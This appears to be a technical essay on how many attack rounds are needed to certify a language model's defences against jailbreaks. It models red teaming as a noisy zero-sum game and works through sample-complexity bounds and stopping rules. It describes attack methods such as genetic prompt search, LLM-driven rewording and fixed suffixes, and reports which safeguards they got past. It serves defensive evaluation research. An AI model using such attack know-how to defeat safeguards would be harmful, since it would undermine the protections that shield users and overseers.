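# How many attack rounds certify an AI model's defence? Sample bounds from pure exploration and noisy zero-sum games

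## Red-team evaluation as a game with noisy outcomes

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it to find out when its safeguards fail. Attackers of language models usually use a "jailbreak", a prompt worded to obtain an answer that the model ought to refuse. Developers red-team a model before release and often continue afterwards. For its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI combined human experts, outside testers and more than 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, and planned to keep automated attacks running during deployment.

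Red teams traditionally looked for examples of failure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a shift towards numbers, above all the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. They treat an observed rate as an estimate of an underlying probability that can't be observed directly. An evaluator needs more or fewer attempts to trust a statement about that probability depending on the statement and the probability itself. Pure-exploration theory, a branch of statistics and machine learning, studies how many noisy samples are needed to reach a given conclusion with a given confidence. Part of it deals with games between two opponents whose payoffs can only be observed with noise, and a red-team evaluation has roughly that form.

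### Three defences and four attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open language model from 2023. Three of them serve as an example here: a priming prompt, which is a fixed instruction that inclines the model towards refusal; a guard model, which is a separate network that classifies requests and responses as safe or unsafe; and a likelihood filter, which blocks requests containing improbable stretches of text. From here on, a defence means the model together with its safeguards, in one fixed version.

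Each defence faced four attacks. A genetic search evolved prompts over many generations. In the LLM-driven attack, a second language model read the replies and reworded the request. The other two attacks, which involved no search, added a fixed suffix to every request or sent the request unchanged.

The test used 100 cases from a public benchmark, each a harmful request that the defence should withstand. A round is one attack tried once on one case against one defence, with one recorded outcome. Every attack tried every case three times, which makes 300 rounds for each pairing of defence and attack. For the two searching attacks, a round covers the whole search on one case, since only the response to the final prompt counts. The judge, another language model working from a rubric, labelled each round a success or a failure for the attacker.

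The guard model failed in 3% of rounds against the genetic search and 19% against the LLM-driven attack, while the priming prompt failed in 75% and 7%, respectively. These figures do not rank the attacks fairly, because the genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per case and the LLM-driven attack tried only 24. This difference makes the guard model's higher failure rate against the LLM-driven attack more striking.

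### Why the same attack succeeds once and fails the next time

A language model normally draws each word at random from a list of likely continuations, with a setting called temperature controlling the amount of randomness. The model may therefore refuse a request once and answer it another time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to the model Llama 2-7B. None succeeded in their main benchmark, which used one response per request. When they sampled 100 responses to each request at the same ordinary temperature, half of the requests succeeded, according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

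A model's responses can vary even with random sampling turned off. Alotaibi and Ahmed always took the most probable next word, yet 6.3% of responses changed when they ran identical prompts again. The changes arose where two candidate words had nearly equal scores, so small differences in the computer's arithmetic determined which one was chosen.

Search-based attacks are themselves partly random. Two independent runs of the genetic search against the undefended model broke overlapping but different sets of cases, with a correlation of 0.62.

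The judge also adds noise. In the same study, when the grader labelled the same response twice, the success-or-failure labels differed in 4.7% of pairs. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the judge returned ten "harmful" verdicts in a row, instead of the usual one. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to zero, so they attribute it entirely to the judge.

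Many evaluations sample each noisy outcome only once. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) ran each prompt once, without setting a random seed, and warns that its responses may not be reproducible.

An attack can be unpredictable in any one round and still have a stable success rate p, the probability that it succeeds in a round. But p means little until the evaluator defines a round. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one method scored 0.89 with 392 responses per request and another scored 0.31 with one response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

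### The payoff matrix

The payoff matrix has a row for each defence and a column for each attack. Each entry is the probability that the defence holds against that attack, which is 1 minus the attack success rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed's rates give the following matrix, with the lowest entry of each row and the highest entry of each column shown at the edges.

| Defence | Genetic search | LLM-driven | Fixed suffix | Plain request | Lowest in row |
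|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priming prompt | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Guard model | 0.97 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Likelihood filter | 0.28 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Highest in column | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |

The defender picks a row and the attacker picks a column. The defender wants the entry where they meet to be high, and the attacker wants it to be low. The game is zero-sum because whatever one side gains, the other loses.

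Suppose each side must choose a single option, called a pure strategy. If the attacker can see the defence before choosing, the defender should pick the row whose lowest entry is highest. This maximin defence is the guard model, which holds with probability at least 0.81 against every listed attack. If the attacker had to commit first, its best choice would be the LLM-driven attack, and the defender would respond with the priming prompt, which holds against that attack with probability 0.93.

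The difference between 0.81 and 0.93 means that this game has no pure equilibrium, which would be a pairing in which neither side would gain by switching alone. Against the guard model, the attacker prefers the LLM-driven attack. The defender would then switch to the priming prompt, the attacker would switch to the genetic search, and the defender would return to the guard model.

Mixed strategies end the chase. A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed probabilities, as when a deployer sends each incoming request to one of two defences by lot. Let the defender use the priming prompt with probability x and the guard model otherwise. The probability of holding is then

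- against the genetic search: 0.25x + 0.97(1 − x) = 0.97 − 0.72x
- against the LLM-driven attack: 0.93x + 0.81(1 − x) = 0.81 + 0.12x

The two are equal at x = 0.16/0.84, or about 0.19, where both are 0.833. The other two attacks do worse against this mixture. The attacker's best mixture uses the genetic search one time in seven and the LLM-driven attack otherwise, which holds every defence to at most 0.833.

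That number is the value of the game, V = max over x of min over y of xᵀAy, where A is the matrix and x and y are the two sides' mixed strategies. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that reversing the order of max and min leaves the value unchanged, so it doesn't matter which side commits to its mixed strategy first. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) applies this theorem to a game between an attacker and a defender who must classify inputs correctly and tell adversarial inputs from natural ones.

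These calculations treat the measured rates as the true rates. The 95% interval for the guard model against the LLM-driven attack runs from 0.76 to 0.85, which is several times wider than the 0.023 the defender gains by mixing, so 300 rounds in that cell are too few to show that mixing helps at all.

The game is also hard to model because the genetic search tuned its prompts to each defence separately, and an attacker facing a randomly chosen defence cannot know which one to tune for. The effect may be small here, because in one run prompts tuned against the guard model also got past the priming prompt 76% of the time.

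### Spending rounds to learn

The classic setting for such problems is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who wants money must balance trying other machines against playing the one that has paid best so far. In pure exploration, the gambler ignores the winnings and plays only to reach a correct conclusion.

A red team could pursue either aim. A team paid for each failure it finds would keep running the genetic search against the priming prompt, since three rounds in four succeed. An evaluator who wants to know which defence is best learns little from the hundredth such success, and would do better to test a cell that is still in doubt. *Maximin Action Identification* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Koolen, 2016) cites a proof by Bubeck and colleagues that no algorithm can be optimal for both aims.

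Garivier and colleagues studied a game much like the evaluator's. One player picks an action, the opponent replies, and the first player wins with an unknown probability. During the learning phase, a single experimenter picks the actions for both sides and sees only who won. An evaluator who runs a chosen attack against a chosen defence is in the same position. The procedure has three parts: a sampling rule for choosing the next pair of actions based on the results so far, a stopping rule for determining when testing may end, and a final recommendation.

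Under fixed confidence, the evaluator chooses an error probability δ, say 0.05, and then tests until the stopping rule allows a conclusion. The probability of an error must be at most δ for every possible matrix. In Garivier and colleagues' version, an error means that the recommended defence's worst entry is more than ε below the best attainable worst entry. The number of rounds is random, so the evaluator cannot know it beforehand. Under a fixed budget, the evaluator sets the number of rounds and tries to make the error probability as small as those rounds allow, but that probability usually depends on the rates that the test is meant to find.

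Alotaibi and Ahmed's evaluation had a fixed budget of 3,600 rounds, with 300 for each of the 12 cells in the matrix above, whether easy or hard. Instance-dependent theory starts from the observation that such a plan wastes rounds. An instance is one set of true, unknown rates. Its difficulty depends largely on its gaps, which are the distances between the rates, or between a rate and a limit, that the evaluation must distinguish. The guard model's worst entry is more than 0.5 above that of either of the other two, so a much smaller number of rounds might have been enough to identify it as the best of the three.

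Neither setting permits an evaluator to watch the results and stop when they look convincing, unless a rule fixed in advance accounts for the repeated looking. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran into this problem in a side analysis on a second model, where a comparison between safeguards had a clear result after two repetitions but not after the third.

### Five things "certified" can mean

An evaluator who calls a defence certified might be making any of five claims. Let the threshold γ be the highest attack success rate the evaluator will accept, which is 0.10 in this example.

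1. *One attack's success rate is below γ.* The guard model appears to pass against the genetic search, with 0.03.
2. *Every listed attack's success rate is below γ.* The guard model fails, because the LLM-driven attack reaches 0.19.
3. *This defence is the best of several.* The guard model is the maximin defence, and by a wide margin.
4. *The value of the game is known to within ε.* The estimate is 0.833, with an uncertainty that the evaluator has still to work out.
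5. *A pair of strategies is close to equilibrium.* The candidate is the pair of mixtures worked out above.

The same data thus support one claim about the guard model and refute another. Calling a defence the best also requires a definition of "best". Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compare defences by the *average* reduction in attack success over five representative attacks, while the maximin rule ranks them by their result against the worst attack alone. In the matrix above, the guard model ranks first by both measures, but the order of the other two defences changes. The priming prompt has the higher average, at 0.755 against 0.743, and the likelihood filter has the higher worst entry.

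Claims 4 and 5 sound alike, but *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games* (Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff, 2023) defines two terms that distinguish them. An ε-good solution is a pair of mixed strategies whose expected payoff lies within ε of the value of the game. An ε-Nash equilibrium is a pair from which neither side can gain more than ε by deviating. Every ε-Nash equilibrium is an ε-good solution, but the converse is false. Suppose, in the example, that the defender always uses the priming prompt while the attacker plays the one-in-seven mixture. The expected payoff is 0.25/7 + 0.93 × 6/7 = 0.833, exactly the value of the game. Yet an attacker who noticed could switch to the genetic search alone and cut the defender's payoff to 0.25. So a pair of strategies can give the correct value even when the defence is terrible. The two claims can also require very different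 numbers of rounds, as the section on equilibria explains.

A decision to deploy usually needs claim 2. The deployer releases one configuration and attackers choose their method after seeing how it behaves, so the worst entry in its row determines how good the defence is. If several configurations are available, claim 3 can help to pick the best one, but that configuration must still meet the threshold. Claim 1 has a narrower use in retesting. OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing that same attack again. The value and the equilibrium matter to a deployer who randomises between defences, a practice that few sources on red teaming describe.

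People sometimes read a sixth claim into the word, that the defence *cannot* fail, which no number of rounds can establish. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that one reproduced failure is strong evidence that a model can produce a harmful output, whereas a test in which no attack succeeded is almost as likely from a model that fails very rarely as from one that never does. The entries of 1.00 in the matrix are results of this second kind.

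### What the game takes for granted

The mathematics applies to red teaming only to the extent that the list of attacks is finite, success rates are fixed, rounds are independent, the judge is unbiased, and attacker and defender have opposed interests. There is reason to doubt each of these assumptions.

The results depend heavily on which attacks are in the finite list. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had left out the LLM-driven attack, the guard model's worst entry would have been 0.97 instead of 0.81, and the guard model and the genetic search would have formed a pure equilibrium with a value of 0.97. Including the attack removed that equilibrium and lowered the value of the game to 0.83. Luo and Han began with 19 attacks and kept those that worked best on undefended models, which they acknowledge may miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. They also left out multi-turn attacks.

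Success rates stay fixed only if the defence does not change during the test. Patching during deployment violates this condition because each patch creates a new defence. The defence can also change less visibly when the evaluator tests a commercial model from outside. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stronger filters to accounts with repeated policy violations, in which case the evaluator's early rounds change the success rates in later ones.

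Rounds are independent if, once the success rate is known, the outcome of one gives no information about the next. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's data, the choice of case accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. For an evaluator who wants to generalise beyond the benchmark, three attempts on each of 100 cases therefore give less information than one attempt on each of 300 different cases. For the two attacks without a search, the repetitions were byte-for-byte identical, so 300 rounds of either attack hold about as much information as 100.

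More rounds average out a judge's random errors, but real judges can also be biased, and then more rounds only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into rarely used languages. Its measured success rate was 96.0% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% with one that also scored how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of the responses had only translated the request back into English.

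The bias can also differ between rows of the matrix. Chouldechova and colleagues show that an attack with true success rate α has an expected measured rate of TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects and FPR is the share of failures that it mislabels as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. An evaluator relying on these rates would choose the system with 0.46 as the better defended, although both are equally vulnerable.

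Finally, the game is zero-sum because the attacker and the defender have opposed interests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) treats red teaming as a zero-sum game to train a safer model, with a reward that also counts helpfulness, so that a bare refusal earns nothing. *MAGIC* (2026) gives the attacker and the defender separate rewards and lets the defender respond after seeing the prompt. The payoff matrix here records only whether the defence holds, so a model that refused every request would have a row of ones and win the game, even though nobody would want to use it. Milder defences also refuse more harmless requests. On 100 such requests, the undefended model refused 8%, the guard model 26% and the priming prompt 39%. A deployer has to set a separate limit on these refusals before deciding which defences to include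 in the matrix.

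## Testing one defence against a fixed list of attacks

A decision to deploy usually rests on the claim that every listed attack succeeds at a rate below the threshold γ. Because the defence is fixed, an evaluator needs only one row of the payoff matrix to test this claim. The row contains the unknown success rates p₁, …, p_K of the K attacks. In each round the evaluator picks an attack and tries it on a randomly drawn case, so pᵢ is the success rate of attack i across the whole set of cases. The defence should pass if the highest rate, p_max, is below γ and fail if it is above.

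A δ-correct test has an error probability of at most δ on every instance. *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean* (Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier, 2018) works out how many rounds such a test needs to decide whether the smallest of several unknown means is below a threshold. For the evaluator, the smallest mean is the lowest entry in the defence's row, and the threshold is 1 − γ. The formulas stay the same if the problem is restated in attack success rates.

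### Telling two instances apart

Suppose there is a single attack with a true success rate of 0.01, and the threshold is 0.05. The defence should pass, but the evaluator must first rule out a success rate of 0.05 or slightly more, at which the defence should fail.

Each round gives some evidence about whether the success rate is 0.01 or 0.05. A failed attempt is 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 times as likely at a rate of 0.01 as at 0.05, while a successful attempt is only a fifth as likely. The logarithms of these ratios add up over rounds. Each failed attempt adds 0.041 and each success subtracts 1.609, so one success cancels the evidence from 39 failures. If the true rate is 0.01, the average gain per round is 0.99 × 0.041 − 0.01 × 1.609, or about 0.0247.

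This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how quickly data from one distribution reveal that they did not come from another. For outcomes with only two values it is

d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the rate that produces the data and q is the rate to be ruled out. It is zero when the two are equal. For rates close together it is roughly (p − q)²/(2q(1 − q)), so halving a small gap leaves about a quarter of the information per round. The order of the arguments matters, since d(0.01, 0.05) is 0.025 and d(0.05, 0.01) is 0.041.

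*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) proved an inequality that turns this into a minimum number of rounds, however the evaluator chooses attacks and decides when to stop. Let μ be the true instance and λ an alternative instance with a different correct verdict. Let N_a be the number of rounds spent on attack a by the time testing ends. *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (Kaufmann and Garivier, 2017) gives a tutorial on the argument, which goes as follows.

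1. Add up the logarithms for all the outcomes. A round with attack a contributes d(p_a, λ_a) on average. By Wald's lemma, which covers sums whose number of terms is itself random, the expected total when testing ends is the sum over attacks of E[N_a] × d(p_a, λ_a).
2. The verdict depends on nothing but the outcomes (and perhaps some coin flips by the evaluator), so it can't distinguish μ from λ better than the outcomes do. The expected total is therefore at least kl(P_μ(pass), P_λ(pass)). Here kl is the same formula as d, applied to the probabilities that the test passes the defence under each instance.
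3. If passing is correct under μ and wrong under λ, a δ-correct test passes with probability at least 1 − δ under μ and at most δ under λ. The divergence between those two probabilities is at least kl(1 − δ, δ), which equals kl(δ, 1 − δ).

The result is

Σ_a E[N_a] d(p_a, λ_a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ).

Statisticians call this a change-of-measure argument because it compares the probability of an event under two measures. The same steps work when the correct verdict is that the defence fails.

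For δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. With one attack at a true rate of 0.01, the evaluator must run at least 2.65/0.0247 = 107 rounds on average. Cutting δ to 0.005 raises the right-hand side only to 5.24, so a tenfold smaller risk of error requires about twice as many rounds. If the true rate is 0.04 instead of 0.01, the gap to the threshold is a quarter as large and the test requires 22 times as many rounds.

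### The least favourable alternative

With several attacks there are many alternatives, and the inequality has to hold for every one of them. Let w_a be the expected share of rounds that goes to attack a, and let τ be the total number of rounds. Then the inequality becomes

E[τ] × Σ_a w_a d(p_a, λ_a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

for every λ in Alt(μ), the set of instances whose correct verdict differs from that of μ. The binding alternative is the one that makes the sum smallest. An evaluator who knew the rates would choose the shares to make this smallest sum as large as possible. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, put this together as

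E[τ] ≥ T\*(μ) × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T\*(μ) = max over w of min over λ in Alt(μ) of Σ_a w_a d(p_a, λ_a).

T\*(μ) is the characteristic time of the instance. Its reciprocal is the most information per round that any allocation can guarantee against the least favourable alternative. The shares that attain this maximum are called oracle weights because computing them requires already knowing the rates.

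*Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play* (Liu, Qin and You, 2025) treats this max-min problem as a zero-sum game between an experimenter, who allocates measurements, and a skeptic, who proposes alternative states of the world in which the experimenter's answer would be wrong. The payoff is information, and the skeptic represents nature or the evaluator's own ignorance. This game is therefore different from the one between defender and attacker, and it would exist even if nobody ever attacked the model.

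The order of play matters in this game too. Suppose 30 attacks each have a success rate of 0.01. If the skeptic commits first to one alternative, such as attack 7 having a rate of 0.05, the experimenter puts every round into attack 7 and gains 0.0247 per round. If the experimenter commits first, the best choice is an even split, and the skeptic can then pick any attack and hold the gain to 0.0247/30 per round. Liu and colleagues close this kind of gap by letting the skeptic choose alternatives at random. A skeptic who picks each attack with equal probability limits the gain to 0.0247/30 per round, however the experimenter allocates the rounds.

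### Why passing costs more than failing

For the test against a threshold, Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier solved the max-min exactly:

- If some attack exceeds γ, T\* = 1/d(p_max, γ).
- If no attack exceeds γ, T\* = Σ_a 1/d(p_a, γ), a sum over all the attacks.

Suppose that no attack's success rate exceeds γ. If one attack's rate were just above γ and the others were unchanged, the correct verdict would be "fail". Only rounds spent on that attack can rule out this alternative, so each attack needs kl(δ, 1 − δ)/d(p_a, γ) rounds of its own. The oracle weights are proportional to 1/d(p_a, γ), so attacks closer to the threshold get more rounds.

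If some attack's success rate exceeds γ, the defence fails. Strong evidence that any one attack exceeds γ rules out every alternative in which the defence passes, because in those alternatives every attack's rate is at most γ. Spending every round on the attack with the highest rate produces this evidence in the fewest rounds.

Tabata, Nakamura and colleagues (2019), in *A Bad Arm Existence Checking Problem*, derived the same pair of bounds with medical diagnosis in mind. One point with a high cancer index is enough to call a tissue sample positive, but every point must be cleared before calling it negative. The instrument that motivated their work takes 1 to 10 seconds per point, and an image has 10,000 to 40,000 points, so stopping at the first clear positive can save hours.

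With 30 attacks, γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 107 rounds per attack, or 3,200 in all, if every attack has a success rate of 0.01. If every rate is 0.04, it is about 2,350 per attack, or 70,600 in all. The defence should pass in both cases, but the bound is 22 times as large in the second. If one attack has a rate of 0.20 and the others 0.01, the bound is 2.65/d(0.20, 0.05), or about 19 rounds in all.

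When attacks have different rates, the allocation of rounds can matter a lot. Suppose 29 attacks have a rate of 0.01 and one has a rate of 0.04. The bound is then about 5,460 rounds, 43% of which go to the one attack near the threshold. An evaluator who gave all 30 attacks the same number of rounds would need at least 70,600 in total, because each attack would get the roughly 2,350 rounds that the one near the threshold needs.

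### The search hidden in the figure of 19

Nineteen rounds would be enough only for an evaluator who already suspected the right attack and just had to confirm it. The formula leaves out the rounds needed to find that attack among the 30, because their number does not grow in proportion to ln(1/δ). At δ = 0.05 this search takes most of the rounds, and it becomes a negligible share only when δ is so small that confirmation takes far more.

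Suppose the evaluator tries every attack 14 times, which takes 420 rounds. The attack with a rate of 0.20 will succeed at least once with probability 0.96. On average, about four of the 29 weak attacks will also succeed at least once, so the evaluator will still have to distinguish the strong attack from those. A better procedure would drop weak attacks earlier or stop the sweep partway, but it would still have to try many weak attacks.

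Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier proved a stronger bound for any δ-correct test whose behaviour does not depend on the order of the list. Such a test must try every attack some minimum number of times on average, even when one attack clearly exceeds the threshold. But the minimum they proved contains the factor 1 − 2δK³, so for 30 attacks it is positive only if δ is below about 1 in 54,000. Even for δ close to zero, it is less than a thousandth of a round per attack in this example. They left improving the dependence on K as an open question.

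*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, 2019) shows that when n options are in random order and m of them are good, the number of samples needed to find one good option grows like n/m. Finding the only strong attack among 30 therefore takes on the order of 30 times as many attack rounds as examining one attack, but if ten are strong, it takes about three times as many. The theorem assumes normally distributed outcomes and has a constant of 1/64, so it supports the n/m scaling but not an exact count. A weak defence can thus be failed in fewer rounds, because its failures are easier to detect and there are more of them to find.

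### When to stop

The lower bound limits every test but does not provide one. For that, the evaluator needs a stopping rule. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier start from a simple one that they call the box rule, because it gives each attack its own confidence interval and the intervals together form a box. Let p̂_a be the observed success rate of attack a after N_a rounds. Then N_a × d(p̂_a, γ) measures the evidence that the true rate lies on the same side of γ as the observed one. The rule is:

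- fail the defence as soon as any one attack has an observed rate above γ and enough evidence;
- pass it as soon as every attack has an observed rate below γ and enough evidence.

The requirement has to allow for the evaluator checking the results after every round, because a run of luck is much more likely to occur at some point than at a single point fixed beforehand. The paper proves that a requirement of 3 ln(1 + ln N_a) plus a constant is sufficient at all times simultaneously. For δ = 0.05 and 30 attacks, the formula for the constant gives 11.8 for clearing an attack and 16.4 for failing the defence because of one attack.

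The two constants differ because of how errors add up across attacks. If the defence deserves to pass, a false alarm about any of the 30 attacks gives the wrong verdict, so the probability of a false alarm on each attack may be only a thirtieth of the total allowed error. If the defence deserves to fail, the evaluator can wrongly pass it only by clearing a particular attack that exceeds γ. That mistake may have probability δ, however many other attacks are on the list, so the evaluator need not divide δ by 30 before clearing each attack. Tabata and colleagues build the same asymmetry into their test.

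The next table compares the lower bound with the number of rounds at which the box rule would stop if the observed rates equalled the true ones.

| True success rates | Information per round, d | Lower bound | Box rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 at 0.01 | 0.0247 | 107 per attack, 3,200 in all | 720 per attack, 21,700 in all |
| All 30 at 0.04 | 0.00113 | 2,350 per attack, 70,600 in all | 16,800 per attack, about 503,000 in all |
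| One at 0.20, the rest at 0.01 | 0.140 | 19 | 156 on the strong attack, plus the search |

The difference is a factor of seven or eight, partly because the tester may check the results after every round and partly because the proof's bounds are loose. In the paper's simulations, the tests never gave a wrong verdict, although the rules allow some. The paper concludes that its thresholds are still quite conservative.

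The guard model from the earlier example shows that the box rule can need more rounds than a fixed-sample test. The LLM-driven attack got past the guard model in 57 of 300 rounds, against a threshold of 0.10, so the evidence is 300 × d(0.19, 0.10), or 11.0. If the rounds were independent and the evaluator had planned to look only once, after 300 rounds, an attack with a true rate of 0.10 would have a probability below 1 in 50,000 of producing an observed rate this high. With four attacks and δ = 0.05, the box rule requires evidence of 19.4 and would have continued the test to about 540 rounds. An ordinary fixed-sample test is better for an evaluator who has a firm sample size and no need to stop early.

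Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier also offer a rule that wastes fewer rounds when failing a defence, by pooling the rounds from a group of attacks that all look strong. If the pooled success rate is convincingly above γ, at least one attack in the group must exceed γ, even if it is unclear which. Suppose all 30 attacks had a rate of 0.20. The pooled rule could stop after about 156 rounds spread across the list, roughly five per attack, while the box rule would need 156 on a single attack. In simulations with 100 options and δ = 0.1, pooling beat the box rule regardless of how many options lay beyond the threshold. The drawback for a red team is that the pooled rule can fail a defence without identifying which attack to fix.

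No stopping rule can help when a rate equals the threshold, because d is then zero and the characteristic time is infinite. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier prove that if every rate equals γ, a δ-correct test stops with probability at most 2δ, so with δ = 0.05 it runs forever with probability at least 0.9. Tabata and colleagues avoid this by using two thresholds. The test must pass a defence if all rates are below the lower threshold and fail it if any rate reaches the upper one. If the highest rate lies between them, either verdict is acceptable.

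The grey zone limits how many rounds any attack can use. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, 30 attacks and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a limit of about 11,400 rounds per attack. The limit is high partly because the formula allows for the noisiest possible outcomes, those of an attack that succeeds half the time. Outcomes of an attack with a success rate of 0.05 have about a fifth of that variance, so a test designed for low rates could set a lower limit.

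### Murphy Sampling

The evaluator must also decide which attack to try next. The oracle weights put every round on the strongest attack if the defence should fail, and spread the rounds over the whole list if it should pass. A sampling rule has to reach the right allocation without knowing in advance which verdict is correct.

Two familiar rules are each optimal in only one case, either when the defence should pass or when it should fail. One computes a confidence interval for every attack and tries the attack with the highest upper limit, since that attack is the main obstacle to passing. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier show that this rule is optimal when the defence should pass. When the defence should fail, the rule still uses a fixed fraction of its rounds on weak attacks, however small δ becomes.

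The other familiar rule is Thompson Sampling, which dates from 1933. It keeps a probability distribution over the attacks' success rates and updates it after each outcome. Before each round, it draws one possible set of rates from that distribution and tries the attack with the highest rate in the set. Over time it concentrates on the attack with the highest actual success rate. This suits confirming that a defence fails, but passing a defence requires clearing the other attacks too.

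Murphy Sampling draws a possible set of rates as before, but if every rate is below γ, it discards the draw and draws again. It then tries the strongest attack in the first draw it keeps. In effect, the evaluator always assumes that some attack exceeds the threshold and looks for the most plausible candidate. The method is named after Murphy's law, which says that whatever can go wrong will.

If the defence should fail, the assumption is true, so after enough rounds the rule discards almost no draws and behaves like Thompson Sampling. If the defence should pass, the assumption is false, and the rule is most likely to pick the attack with the least evidence to rule it out. It picks attack a with probability roughly proportional to exp(−N_a d(p_a, γ)), where N_a d(p_a, γ) measures that evidence. An attack with 3 units less evidence than another is about 20 times as likely to be tried next,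 so the evidence evens out across the list, as it does under the oracle weights.

The paper proves that the shares of rounds converge to the oracle weights in both cases, assuming that the possible rates stay within a bounded range and that the starting distribution does not come close to ruling any of them out. The rule has no parameter to tune and does not use δ, which appears only in the stopping rule. Its main practical drawback is that it discards draws, and this becomes very common once the evidence for passing is strong. In the paper's experiments, the test stopped before this became a problem.

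Those experiments used simulated outcomes with normally distributed noise to test whether any mean lay below zero. With ten means spread evenly from −1 to 1, Murphy Sampling needed fewer rounds than the confidence-limit rule under every stopping rule tried. With five means between 0.5 and 1, the two performed about equally and Thompson Sampling did far worse. The simulations did not resemble a language model, and attacks that succeed a few per cent of the time give more skewed outcomes than normal noise does. The convergence theorem, however, does cover success-or-failure outcomes.

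A more direct approach is to estimate the rates, compute the oracle weights from the estimates and sample in those proportions. Garivier and Kaufmann do this in Track-and-Stop, their method for finding the best of several options, but they warn that early errors can become permanent because an option that looks bad at first receives few further samples. An attack with a success rate of 0.20 fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time, which would make it look like one of the safest on the list. Track-and-Stop therefore gives every option a minimum number of samples that grows like the square root of the total. Murphy Sampling doesn't need this minimum because the uncertainty about a rarely tried attack makes it a likely candidate for the one that exceeds the permitted success rate.

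### Planning with a bound that depends on the answer

The characteristic time depends on the attacks' success rates, which the evaluator does not know before the test. The same 30 attacks require at least 3,200 rounds if the rates are 0.01, but at least 70,600 if they are 0.04. The evaluator therefore cannot use the bound to set a budget in advance.

The same obstacle arises in research on fixed budgets. In *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification*, Balagopalan, Li and colleagues (2026) study how to find the best of several options. They describe an easy way to turn a fixed-confidence method into a fixed-budget one, by choosing the δ whose expected duration matches the budget, but reject it as impractical because the constants in that calculation depend on the unknown instance. Their own method tries a range of values for δ, starting with the strictest,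 and cuts off any run that exceeds its share of the budget. It works without knowing the constants, and the budget it needs exceeds the fixed-confidence requirement only by logarithmic factors.

However, this does not give an evaluator a certificate, because the guaranteed error probability still contains the unknown constant. Someone who has used up the budget therefore cannot say how reliable the answer is. As Balagopalan and colleagues note, the fixed-budget setting does not require certification. Other results suggest that the problem is fundamental. *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016) proves that a fixed-budget method that does not know the difficulty of its instance incurs a penalty of order ln K on some instances, while a fixed-confidence method adapts without that knowledge. Degenne (2023), in *On the Existence of a Complexity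 in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, shows that for several fixed-budget tasks, including simply deciding which of two success rates is higher, no single method achieves the best possible error rate on every instance.

The evaluator never has to know T\*, which answers the circularity objection. The box rule uses only the observed rates, the round counts, γ and δ. It is δ-correct for every instance and any way of choosing attacks, so a wrong guess about the rates can lengthen the test but cannot make its verdict less reliable. Evidence builds up faster if the rates are 0.01 than if they are 0.04, so the test ends sooner. With Murphy Sampling, the test's duration provably approaches the shortest that any δ-correct method could achieve on the same instance, even one designed with knowledge of the oracle weights.

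I find no flaw in this reply to the charge of circular reasoning, but it doesn't give an evaluator enough to set a budget of attack rounds.

The bound is on the expected number of rounds, and individual tests vary widely around it. When an attack has a success rate of 0.01, 107 rounds contain no successes about 34% of the time and two or more about 29% of the time. Each success cancels the evidence from 39 failed attacks, so two equally good defences can need very different amounts of testing.

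Meeting the bound is also necessary but not sufficient. Running 107 rounds per attack and then stopping does not justify a pass with δ = 0.05, even if the observed rates are all 0.01. The verdict has to come from a stopping rule or from a fixed-sample test planned beforehand. The table above shows how many more rounds the box rule requires.

Finally, known methods match the bound only as δ goes to zero. For a single attack with a rate of 0.01, the box rule needs about 6.7 times the lower bound at δ = 0.05, and still 1.8 times the bound at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier acknowledge that their experiments at moderate δ needed substantially more samples than the asymptotic formula predicts, and they describe the best possible performance in that range as an open problem. Red-team evaluations fall in that range, since hardly anyone needs an error probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰.

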